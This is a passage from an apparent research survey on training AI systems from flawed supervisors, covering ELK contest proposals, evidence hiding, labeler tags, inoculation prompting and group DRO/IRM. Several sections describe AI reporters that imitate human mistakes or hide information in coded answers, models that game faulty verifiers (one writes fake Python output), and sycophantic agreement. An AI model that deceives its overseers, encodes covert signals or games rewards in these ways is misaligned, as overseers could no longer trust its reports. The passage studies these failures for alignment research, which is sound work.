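Other contestants proposed rewarding answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes, or answers that are hard to predict. If the diamond is safe in one scene and stolen in another with identical footage, only the direct translator's answer changes.

A reporter can earn this reward by answering at random. It works out what a person would believe from the footage, then uses an irrelevant detail of the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities. Suppose the footage would leave a person 90% sure that the diamond is safe, but thieves have taken it in only 1% of the scenes with that footage. The translator's answers vary by 0.08 bits and the ordinary simulator's by zero. If a reporter says "gone" in a random 10% of the scenes, its answers vary by 0.47 bits, so it earns the largest reward even though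 its answers are unrelated to the thefts.

Random answers sometimes contradict the training labels, which raises the reporter's loss. But those labels come from scenes that people can judge with confidence. If a person would be 99.9% sure of the answer, the random reporter departs from it only once in a thousand scenes, so the loss that the developer can measure rises only slightly.

A more developed version rewards only variation that another AI can use. The developer trains an auxiliary model to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and rewards the reporter when the guesses are good. Honest answers describe the predictor's state directly, but an auxiliary model with limited computing power might be unable to work out that state from random-looking answers.

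The reporter could still pass information in code. It might vary the wording of an answer without changing its meaning, or signal through its answers to questions that people can't settle. Several contestants responded by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that blocked the simple codes, because defeating those proposals required a further pessimistic assumption that a reporter can efficiently hide information in its choice among complete, consistent stories. Hiding information this way is easier when a person can't tell whether someone has tampered with the camera, because many different stories then fit the footage, and the reporter can use whether tampering took place as part of its code.

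## Hiding from the student the evidence the supervisor used

A developer who knows what misled the supervisor can leave it out of the student's input. The supervisor labels each item using all the evidence, and the student trains on those labels without the misleading part. Mistakes that follow a pattern in the full evidence then look random given the student's input, and random mistakes average out with enough labels. Concept erasure and adversarial penalties instead try to remove a cue after the student has read it, and traces tend to remain.

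### Turning a pattern into noise

Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions about short documents. A random 20% of the documents have a misleading footnote, and the supervisor gets all the questions about those wrong and all the others right. A student that sees the footnotes can fit the labels perfectly by working out the right answer and reversing it when there is a footnote. It ends up 80% accurate, like its supervisor.

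If the developer deletes the footnotes, the remaining text doesn't show which labels are wrong. The best-fitting student then gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every document, so rounding its output always gives the truth. Its total cross-entropy over 10,000 labels is about 5,000 nats. An imitator with access to the footnotes could reduce that to zero, but without them a student can only get below 5,000 by memorizing individual labels, so imitation loses its advantage.

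More generally, let v be what the student sees of an item, and let η(v) be the supervisor's error rate among items with the same v. If v determines the correct answer, the best-fitting student gives that answer probability 1 − η(v). The student's best guess is therefore right wherever η(v) is below one half.

The student needs more labels as the error rate approaches one half. At an error rate of 20%, the majority of 25 labels on equivalent items is wrong about 0.04% of the time. At 40%, the majority is wrong 15% of the time, and reducing that to 2% takes about 100 labels.

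The two kinds of error may also have different rates. Suppose the supervisor wrongly says "yes" to 60% of the items whose answer is "no", and wrongly says "no" to 10% of those whose answer is "yes". The student then gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 when the answer is "no" and 0.9 when it is "yes", so rounding at 0.5 produces "yes" every time. A cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9 would still separate the two groups perfectly, but the developer has to know roughly where to put it.

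The labels become useless only when the two error rates add up to 1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the same quantity for reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and a verifier rewards the ones it accepts. Random verifier errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.3 in this example.

### Groups the student can tell apart

The error rate has to be below one half in every group of items that the student can distinguish, not just on average. Suppose footnotes are still on 20% of documents overall, but on 60% of those about law and 10% of the rest. The developer deletes the footnotes, but the student can still see which documents are about law.

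| Documents | Share of all documents | Had a footnote | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Other topics | 80% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Most labels on law questions are wrong, so the best-fitting student answers every law question wrong. Its overall accuracy is the same as its supervisor's, so its PGR is 0, but it does worse than the supervisor on law.

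A student might not learn this exception if training stops early, because treating law differently lowers the loss by only about 1,060 units over 10,000 labels. Copying every error when the footnotes are visible lowers it by 5,000, so early stopping is less likely to prevent that.

A more capable student can distinguish more groups and may infer the hidden evidence from what remains. Suppose the developer deletes the footnotes but leaves the asterisks that point to them. Asterisks appear in 90% of the documents that had a footnote and, for other reasons, in 10% of those that didn't. About 69% of the documents with an asterisk then have a wrong label. The best-fitting student reverses its answer on all documents with an asterisk and is 74% accurate, which is worse than its supervisor, because the developer didn't fully hide the evidence.

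Weaker clues do less harm. When 20% of the labels are wrong, a clue changes the student's answer only if it is more than four times as common among the wrongly labeled items as among the correctly labeled ones. A clue below that threshold only makes the student less confident.

### How much error a linear student inherits

The student can also lack the supervisor's evidence because the two represent the input differently. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, give the example of identifying a car's brand when the supervisor relies on the car's design and the student on its logo. If the supervisor learned from a small, noisy dataset, the resulting mistakes depend on details of the design that have almost nothing to do with the logo, so they act like independent label noise when the student trains on the supervisor's labels.

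Their analysis covers linear models in which the supervisor uses d_w dimensions of the input, the student uses d_s, and the two share d_o. If the student trains on N weak labels, its error from the supervisor's noisy training, as a fraction of the supervisor's own, is

[d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / d_w.

More labels shrink only the second term. In the simulations, the supervisor had 200 dimensions and the student had 100. With 10,000 weak labels, the formula gives 6% if the two models share 10 dimensions and 46% if they share 90. On a real task, estimating people's ages from photographs, the share of the performance gap that students recovered was also closely related to this overlap.

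The formula covers only errors that would change if the supervisor trained on a different sample. A settled misconception would stay the same, and Dong and colleagues don't show that the student filters it out. When the noise in their simulations was small, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear regression, where the student copies the supervisor's error one-for-one in the directions it learns and filters out the supervisor's noise elsewhere.

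Li and Cai allow for settled errors too. For squared error and a student that makes the best linear fit to the labels from a fixed set of features, they show that

student's gain = supervisor's error that the student can't represent − part of the truth that the student can't represent.

In two constructed cases, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The formula gives these numbers if the student misses 2 units of the truth in both cases and filters out 4 units of error in the first and 1 in the second.

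Hiding evidence can increase both terms, because the evidence that misled the supervisor may also be necessary for the right answer. Suppose half of the footnotes in the first example contain a correction that reverses the answer, and the supervisor ignores it. The other half are irrelevant, but they lead the supervisor to reverse its answer. A student that never sees footnotes learns to answer from the main text, so it is right on 90% of documents, compared with the supervisor's 80%. It can't reach 100% without reading the footnotes. If every footnote contained a correction that the supervisor ignored, hiding them would make the student no more accurate than the supervisor.

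### Experiments on how easily students copy errors

Burns and colleagues found that students barely beat supervisors that used only some of the students' features, but did much better when the same number of label errors were random. Both students and supervisors were linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on science questions. The supervisors used only the first 10 to 1,000 features, learned from 10,000 correct labels, and reached accuracies of 57.6% to 84.5%. They then labeled another 13,000 questions to train students that used all the features.

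Students agreed with these supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

Mixing the two kinds of error shows their separate effects most clearly. The 300-feature supervisor was 80.3% accurate, and flipping a random 10% of its labels lowered their accuracy to about 74%. The student averaged out the flips and recovered to close to 80% accuracy, but it kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

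No evidence was withheld from these students. The supervisors saw less than the students did, the reverse of the footnote example. The random errors show what perfect hiding could achieve, but hiding real evidence is unlikely to work as well, because the errors that the hidden evidence causes may cluster in some groups of questions, while random flips are equally common in all of them.

Putting the supervisor's answer in every prompt is the opposite of withholding information from the student, and it brought PGR close to zero even with the confidence loss. A developer could accidentally create a milder version of this problem, for instance by leaving a labeler's comments in the student's input.

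Adding random noise to the weak labels is not a substitute for hiding evidence. Burns and colleagues found that it made students match the supervisor's labels less closely, especially early in training, but left them no more accurate in the end. The footnote example suggests why. If the footnotes stay visible and the developer flips 10% of the labels at random, the imitator's advantage over 10,000 labels falls from about 5,000 units to 2,500. But the noise makes all the labels less reliable without hiding which ones are wrong. The supervisor's answer is still the most likely label on every document, so the best-fitting student still copies it.

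### When the student produces the cue itself

A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that hid a supervisor's evidence from a student. The nearest is a study of reinforcement learning by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which compares random errors with ones the model can learn to exploit. They trained two small open models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier with deliberate faults:

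- **Random errors:** At moderate rates, these slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy.
- **Rejecting correct answers in a certain format:** This also only slowed training, because the model learned to avoid the format.
- **Accepting answers that were nearly right:** Accuracy stopped improving at a lower level. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer.
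- **Accepting any answer that contained a certain word:** With "Certainly", accuracy again leveled off too low. With "python", it collapsed to almost zero, because the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. The rate changed as the model learned to produce whatever triggered a reward. The condition on error rates can therefore hold at first and fail later.

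Withholding evidence wouldn't have helped here, because the cues were in the model's own answers. Reward models pose a related problem. A developer can hide the name of a reply's author, but a reward model needs the reply's text to score it, and can usually detect the length from that text.

Human mistakes may not have a separate cue to remove either. If a labeler believes a popular myth, a question about the myth is enough to trigger the error, and the developer can't remove the question from the student's input. A student that knows the myth from pretraining can predict the error. Labelers may get well over half of such questions wrong.

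### Masking the reporter's input

Some entries in the ELK contest applied this idea to the SmartVault. The human simulator relies on the camera footage, but hiding only the footage from the reporter would achieve little, because the reporter could still recover it from the predictor's internal state. Contestants therefore looked for ways to remove information from the whole system.

One proposal was to delete random parts of the input. If a deleted frame might have shown a clue to the theft, the simulator has to predict whether a person would have seen it. The Alignment Research Center replied that the simulator can predict the person's most likely answer from the remaining input. It can also use the fact that the training data includes only scenes where the person was confident. Like the obfuscated simulator, this version can still be simpler and faster than direct translation, because masking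 the input makes the task harder for the direct translator too.

Masking could even favor the simulator. Suppose that, among scenes that look the same after masking, a person with the full footage would be sure the diamond is safe in 50%, sure it is gone in 30%, and unsure in 20%. The person is always right when sure, and the diamond is gone in 90% of the unsure cases. An honest reporter would assign a 48% chance that it is gone. But the training data leaves out the unsure cases, so only 37.5% of its labels are "gone", and a simulator that predicts 37.5% has the lower loss.

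### Limiting which activations the reporter reads

Another approach limits which parts of the predictor's computation the reporter can use. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing a reporter for reading results that the predictor computes late. This would penalize the human simulator more than the translator, because the human simulator needs the predicted video, which is computed last, while the translator can stop reading once the predictor has computed the diamond's location.

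In one counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and only then tries to steal the diamond. The predictor can determine that a person will see nothing wrong before it determines whether the theft succeeds. A reporter can therefore stop earlier than an honest one if it answers "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that a person will think so.

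A developer could instead allow the reporter only a small, fixed set of activations for each question, so that it can't choose whichever ones reveal the person's belief soonest. But the predictor may not store each kind of fact in a fixed place. If it keeps a running list of claims about the world, for example, a claim's position could depend on the order in which the predictor found it. The fixed set could then leave out activations that even an honest reporter would need.

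Contestants also suggested training many reporters on random subsets of the activations, hoping that some subsets would allow translation but not simulation. The Alignment Research Center objected that simulation may need far fewer activations than translation. In that case, almost every subset large enough for translation could also be large enough for simulation.

### Compressing the predictor's state

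The proposals to compress the predictor's state won prizes. A separate model, the compressor, turns the state into a summary, which the reporter uses to answer a chosen set of questions. The developer rewards the compressor for making the summary as short as possible, or penalizes it when another model can reconstruct the camera footage from the summary. The developer hopes the summary will record what happened to the diamond but contain too little about the footage to reveal what a person would think.

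In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, the imitation happens in the compressor instead, which still has access to everything. The compressor works out how likely a person would consider each possible combination of answers, and uses those probabilities to encode a combination as briefly as possible. The summary reveals nothing about the footage beyond what follows from the answers, but the answers repeat the person's mistakes. The summary can also be shorter than an honest one, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that has no meaning to a person.

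This may take too much computation to be practical. The simplest version lists every combination of answers, and 30 yes-or-no questions have about a billion combinations. Shortcuts exist in some settings, but it is a further pessimistic assumption that one always exists. The Alignment Research Center expects the best compressor in practice to do something like direct translation for some parts of the state and something closer to human imitation for others.

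## Telling the student who labelled each example

Conditional training makes the supervisor's errors easier for the student to predict, whereas hiding evidence makes them harder to predict. Each training example has a tag that identifies its labeler or describes the quality of the oversight, and the student learns to predict the label from the question and the tag. At test time, the developer sets the tag to the best labeler, or to an ideal labeler who doesn't appear in the training data.

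For a question x, a tag c identifying the labeler, and that labeler's answer y, the loss is −log p(y | x, c). With enough data, the best-fitting student gives each answer the probability that labeler c would choose it. Copying a novice's mistakes lowers the loss only on examples with the novice's tag, so the student can keep those mistakes out of its other answers, whereas a student trained without tags has to learn one blend of all its supervisors.

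### A novice, an expert and a panel

Suppose a novice, an expert and a panel of experts each label a third of the SmartVault's scenes. The table shows how often each wrongly answers "safe" when the diamond is gone. The last column extends the pattern to a hypothetical better panel.

| How the thief hid the theft | Novice | Expert | Panel | Better panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy fake | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
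| Good fake | 96% | 48% | 24% | 12% |
| Doctored camera | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A student trained without tags fits the average of the three labelers, who call a good fake "safe" 56% of the time on average. It therefore gives "safe" a probability of 56%, which rounds to the wrong answer. A student trained with tags gives "safe" a probability of 24% when the tag is set to "panel", which rounds to the right answer. If nothing in the scenes predicts which good fakes the panel misses, this student is more accurate than the panel.

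The student can also learn how errors shrink along the series. The developer has no correct answers, so they can't draw up this table, but a student that represents where the diamond is could learn that each step up halves the errors on fakes. It could then apply that pattern to a tag such as "perfect labeler".

Two students could pass training and still answer differently under the new tag. One reports the truth in every scene, while the other answers as a better panel would, catching nearly all the fakes but none of the doctored cameras. No training example carries the new tag, so the two students have identical losses if they give the same answers under the novice, expert and panel tags.

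The trend in the labels favors the better panel. Suppose 500 of 1,000 thefts involve clumsy fakes, 400 good fakes and 100 doctored cameras. The novice would miss 684 of them, the expert 392 and the panel 246. The drop in misses halves from 292 to 146, and if it keeps halving, the misses level off at 100, all from doctored cameras. The student has to break with a pattern that held at every level it saw in order to report the truth.

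The student might still answer truthfully under a new tag that describes a careful, unbiased labeler, because pretraining text associates such judgment with being right, and "the truth, plus errors that vanish as the labeler improves" is a simple rule. But to fit the labels, the student has to learn that people call a scene safe when the camera has been doctored, and it can reuse that knowledge under the new tag without learning anything more.

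### Tags that no labeler could have produced

Several entries in the ELK contest proposed training on a series of increasingly careful human judgments. The Alignment Research Center writes H(n) for the nth overseer and assumes that the judgments become correct when n is large enough. The student trains on H(1) to H(N), and the developer hopes it will generalize to the truth.

Without tags identifying who labelled each example, the student may learn to simulate H(M), an overseer somewhat better than any in the training data, instead of translating the predictor's internal state. If simulating H(M) is simpler and faster, nothing in training favors translation. H(M) may still miss some kinds of tampering.

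Tags can rule out a student that always answers as a single fixed H(M) would, because that student would fail to reproduce the earlier overseers' mistakes. The student has to learn how the answers depend on the tag n. But the simplest way to do that is probably to model how the developer's data was produced, and then predict which labels would accompany a given n. Such a model has no truthful answer for an n that the process could never produce. It may behave badly, or treat the tag as an accident.

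A rough calculation shows how the accident could happen. Suppose the developer sets n to 1,000. In the student's model of the data, a real thousandth-level panel accounts for one record in a million, and a typing error in an ordinary record produces "1000" once in 10,000. On seeing that tag, the student assigns a 99% probability to a typing error and answers roughly as an average labeler would. It calls about 55% of good fakes safe, compared with 24% under the panel's tag, so asking for an ideal labeler has made the student worse.

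Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Some methods train a model to predict actions from the situation and the total reward that followed, then ask it for a high reward. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) explains that this can fail even with infinite data, because a high reward may have come from chance. If the only way to earn $10 is a bet that wins one time in ten and otherwise loses $5, every run that earned $10 took the bet. A model asked for $10 will therefore take the bet too, although it loses $3.50 on average.

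*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between the success criterion and the real objective. When the two match, conditioning on success improves behavior, though sometimes very little. By loose analogy, it is safer to condition the model on the tag of the best labeler who actually took part, but the model then keeps that labeler's blind spots.

### Evaluation-Conditioned Training

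*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an ideal tag. Each prompt starts with a tag that describes the evaluator in ordinary language. The researchers compared this method with training on the same data without tags, and with a control that shuffled the tags so that they no longer matched the feedback.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,300 responses to political prompts. Each response followed one of four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and the tag described the profile. At test time, the tag specified an "unbiased" perspective, which no training example had. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the student treated both sides evenly across 1,350 new pairs of opposing requests.

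The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check one-digit additions. Half of the user's answers were wrong. The reward depended on a "suggestibility" score s:

| Model's reply | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "You are correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| "You are incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The tag gave s as a percentage of 1.5, so the student saw levels from 33% to 100%. The main test set the tag to 0%, to represent an evaluator who gives no credit for agreeing with a wrong answer.

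The results are averages over five training runs for politics and nine for arithmetic.

| Result | Before fine-tuning | No tags | Shuffled tags | Correct tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed on politics | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Refusals on politics | 8.7% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy on arithmetic | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |
| False agreement on arithmetic | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |

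The false-agreement figures seem to be shares of all problems, since accuracy and false agreement before fine-tuning add up to exactly 100%. If so, the original model accepted practically every wrong answer, and correct tags cut false agreement by more than half. But accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. The model learned to follow the tag in six of the nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

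Harris and colleagues also varied the tag from 0% to 100%. False agreement rose as the tag described a more suggestible evaluator, and was much lower at strict levels, including those below 33% that were left out of training. The students without tags or with shuffled tags agreed too often at every level. In the successful runs, the pattern therefore held beyond the training range.

However, that pattern was easy to continue. Rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it whenever s was below 1, which was true of half the training examples. The correct behavior at the 0% tag was therefore behavior that the reward already favored at every level from 33% to 67%. The average s was exactly 1, so without a usable tag, accepting a wrong answer earned as much on average as rejecting it, which may be why the two controls stayed close to where they started. Harris and colleagues also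 used correct answers from outside the training range, because they chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at a tag of about 17%.

The political result is harder to interpret as extrapolation. "Unbiased" lies between the progressive and conservative profiles, so a student could reach it by balancing two opposite slants. The original model was also more even-handed than any fine-tuned one, though it refused more often. The tags therefore limited the damage from slanted data without eliciting a new ability. A Claude model closely related to the judge also wrote the training responses, so the judge may have favored their style.

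Neither experiment includes an error that every evaluator in training shares, like the doctored camera. Harris and colleagues discuss the risk that a student will discount a tag it finds implausible. It might use tags only to identify real evaluators it knows about, and ignore descriptions that don't match any of them. They expect students to trust the description to some extent, because it gives them information they would otherwise lack, but say they are uncertain. They concede that the tags may describe the feedback inaccurately, but argue that describing flawed feedback is still easier than giving flawless feedback.

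### Averaged labelers and invented sources

Tags for real people have also worked when the tag used at test time stood for someone who labelled none of the training data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Chinese Opinion Expressions with Extremely-Noisy Crowdsourcing Annotations*, had 70 students mark the phrases that expressed opinions in Chinese social media posts. Their model learned eight numbers for each student and used them to adjust how it processed a sentence. At test time they gave it the average of all the students' numbers as a stand-in for an expert.

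The averaged annotator reached an F1 score of 53.9 out of 100, where F1 penalizes both missed phrases and false ones. Training on the majority vote reached 52.4, and training on experts' labels reached 57.1. Training also on blends of two annotators who had labeled the same sentence made the averaged tag less unfamiliar to the model and raised the score to 54.6, a little under halfway from the majority vote to the expert labels. Averaging can cancel annotators' individual quirks, but it has no obvious way to remove a mistake they all make.

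In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of its text during pretraining. They later prompted the model with a made-up domain suited to each benchmark, such as one for a fact-quiz site. This raised its average score on ten benchmarks from 56.7 to 57.2, while a model pretrained without domains gained only 0.1. The made-up domains presumably helped because their words resemble the words in real domains.

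Real domains could matter more. On one set of commonsense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no domain, 60.9% with a trivia site's domain and 53.6% with the domain of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The trivia domain may only have indicated what kind of answer to give, so this doesn't show that the model can surpass its best sources. *Beyond URLs* (2025) tried document quality scores as tags and found that fine-grained scores sped up pretraining but coarse ones didn't. This suggests that a developer should distinguish more levels of oversight than "good" and "bad".

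A student that trains only on tagged examples may also depend on having a tag. When Gao and colleagues tagged documents with their source domains throughout pretraining, the model scored 28.8% on difficult science questions without a tag, compared with 42.7% for ordinary pretraining. They avoided this by leaving out the domains for the last tenth of training. With weak labels, doing so would bring back the original problem of fitting untagged labels from a mixture of supervisors.

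### Learning which sources to trust

A tag can also affect how much a model learns from an example. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people, with their names replaced by aliases. Other training examples began with one of two random strings and linked each alias to a name. Links with one string always matched the answers elsewhere in the data, and links with the other never did.

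The model then trained on links for new aliases, without questions showing which links were right. Afterward it answered questions about the new aliases better when their links had included the reliable string. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the model must have learned in the first stage which string to trust. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it appeared only in models with at least about a billion parameters.

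This differs from a labeler tag, which selects among things the student has already learned. The test questions carried no string, so the string had changed what the model learned. A student that behaved this way with weak labels might learn less from the novice without needing an ideal tag, but it would first need other data showing who was reliable.

Trust in a source can also override the evidence. When the strings were accurate for 95% of the people, the model relied more on the string than on whether a link fitted the other data. A student might similarly trust a panel with a good record even on scenes where the panel is blind.

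When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on links tagged with a brand-new string than on links tagged with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, and the result reversed when they merged the two stages. A tag with no established meaning can evidently have effects that a developer wouldn't predict.

Signs of credibility may also have little effect if the training data never shows that they matter. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that asserted false claims. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with well-known ones, or removing every sign of authority, barely changed how firmly the models believed the claims. Rewriting technical passages in everyday language weakened belief somewhat. Telling the student that a labeler is an expert may therefore be less effective than giving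 it examples in which the expert turns out to be right.

### Asking for the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting uses a tag that describes the flaw in the labels. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and removes it at test time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

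In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate group (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on flawed training data. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after fine-tuning than before. In another experiment, every restaurant review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data.

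Unlike labeler tags, inoculation needs only one source of labels, and the developer doesn't have to know which examples are wrong. But the developer does have to know what the flaw is. To write an instruction to overlook doctored cameras, for example, the developer must already suspect that the labelers overlook them, whereas a labeler tag requires only a record of who labeled each example. In a forum post, Mallen notes that supervised fine-tuning seems to need quite specific instructions, while general ones have worked in reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs.

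A person's name can serve as the instruction once the model has learned to associate that person with a behavior. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to write in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then trained it on responses written in Spanish and in capitals. Calling it Bob during this training suppressed Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did, but calling it Alice was less effective at suppressing capitals. A novice's name might isolate the novice's errors in the same way, though apparently not reliably.

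Part of the benefit doesn't depend on what the instruction means. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that training with any fixed prompt can tie the learned behavior to that prompt, so the behavior fades when the prompt is removed. This can also weaken the behavior that training was meant to teach. The effect is less likely to account for the results of Evaluation-Conditioned Training, because students trained with shuffled tags were also given an unfamiliar tag at test time and showed no improvement.

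The flaw also remains in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used training data that made a model identify itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers. Inoculation often eliminated this under ordinary prompts, but restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented "quarantine" token to contain bad behavior, and found that other cues in the prompt could bring some of it back without the token. A student trained with labeler tags has to retain the novice's errors to predict them, so a test question that resembles the novice's examples might trigger those errors even under the panel's tag.

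Suppressing a flaw may also leave the student unable to give the right answer. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on math problems in which the user's solution was always correct. Most of the instructions they tried that told the model to assume the solution was correct made it less likely to endorse wrong solutions later. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". They measured agreement with wrong solutions separately from accuracy on problems where the user offered no solution. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the benchmark to block shortcuts and required the model both to reject the false claim and to give the correct answer. Inoculated models rarely did both.

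## Training on several supervisors with different errors

A student trained with labeler tags learns each supervisor's mistakes separately. A developer can instead leave out the tags and look for one rule that predicts every supervisor's labels equally well. A rule that matches one supervisor's mistakes won't predict the others' labels, while the truth should predict all of them. This approach compares labels from different sources, whereas the consistency penalties described earlier compare a single student's answers with each other.

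### Two training objectives

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all labels, so a supervisor who labels more questions has more influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) divides the data into groups and minimizes the loss on whichever group the student fits worst. If each supervisor e is a group and R_e is the student's average loss on that supervisor's labels, the objective is

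min over students, max over supervisors e: R_e(student).

Copying one supervisor's habit makes the student fit the others worse, which raises the maximum.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every group. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of telling cows from camels. Green pastures appear in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Because the link between grass and cows varies, a classifier should ignore it and use the animal's shape, which has the same relationship to the label in every country.

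Formally, IRM seeks a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every group at once. With cross-entropy, this means that items with the same features must have the same label probabilities whichever supervisor labeled them. The practical version adds a penalty to the usual loss:

Σ over e of [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here Φ is the student's output score and w multiplies it. The derivative is zero when the fit to supervisor e wouldn't improve if all the answers were slightly more or less confident.

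### Three supervisors and a popular myth

Suppose supervisors A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions. A misreads tables, B misreads double negatives and C makes mistakes with percentages. All three believe the same popular myth.

| Kind of question | Share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 60% | right | right | right |
| Has a table | 10% | wrong | right | right |
| Has a double negative | 10% | right | wrong | right |
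| Involves percentages | 10% | right | right | wrong |
| Touches on the myth | 10% | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Supervisors A, B and C are each 80% accurate. A labels a random 70% of the training questions, and B and C label 15% each. A mislabels the questions with tables, so 70% of the labels on those questions are wrong. Ordinary training copies A's mistakes, and the student ends up 80% accurate.

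Group DRO gives the right answer a probability of 2/3 on all three kinds of question where one supervisor errs, so rounding gives the right answer and accuracy rises to 90%. It does this by weighting the supervisors equally, however many questions each one labeled. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, worst-case training amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the groups' losses.

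Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also reaches 90%. On questions with tables, supervisor A's labels are always wrong and those of supervisors B and C are always right, so no single probability fits all three. The student has to ignore whether a question has a table, as well as the cues that mislead B and C.

Neither group DRO nor IRM corrects the myth. A student that repeats the myth disagrees with each supervisor on 10% of questions, compared with 20% for a student that is always right, so group DRO selects the student that repeats the myth. The myth also passes IRM's invariance test because it predicts every supervisor's labels equally well, and learning it lowers the IRM loss by about 1,900 units over 10,000 labels compared with using the truth alone.

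Outvoting one supervisor's private errors also depends on the supervisors labeling the same kinds of question. If only A labels the questions with tables, the student can copy A's mistakes on those questions without fitting B's or C's labels any worse.

### When one supervisor is worse than the others

Group DRO can give a bad supervisor too much influence. Suppose supervisors A and B are always right, C is wrong on a recognizable 30% of questions, and each labels a third of the data. On those questions, ordinary training gives the right answer a probability of 2/3. Group DRO gives it 1/2, because at 1/2 the loss on C's labels equals the loss on A's and B's. If C also makes random mistakes on other questions, the probability falls below 1/2 and C's wrong answer becomes the more likely one. A developer can correct for this by subtracting a baseline from each supervisor's loss, but must know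 how noisy each supervisor is to set it.

IRM also has trouble when supervisors differ in accuracy. Suppose A is right on 95% of the questions that don't touch on the myth, and C on 80%. A student that uses only the truth would need to be 95% confident to fit A and 80% confident to fit C, so strict invariance rules out that student.

### Earlier benchmarks

Both methods have a mixed record on the problem they were designed for, in which the labels are mostly correct and the groups are different sources of data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that group DRO alone fails in large networks because they can fit every training example, so the loss is close to zero in the worst group as well as on average. Adding a strong penalty on large weights or stopping training early raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on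 three tasks.

The results were less encouraging when the test data came from a group absent from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the best published results. On five of these datasets, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists average accuracies of 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for group DRO.

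Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color is a misleading cue, should suit IRM especially well. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports average accuracies of 52.7% for ordinary training, 53.2% for IRM and 53.3% for group DRO. When the link between color and label was reversed at test time, all three scored about 21%, so they still relied on color.

One possible reason is that a model can easily keep the IRM penalty low without learning anything invariant. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that has almost no penalty and matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data. On data far enough from the training groups, it behaves like a predictor produced by ordinary training.

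Tuning is also difficult. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because the developer has no data from the group on which the model must perform well. With weak labels, choosing λ raises the same problem as choosing when to stop training.

### RAVEN

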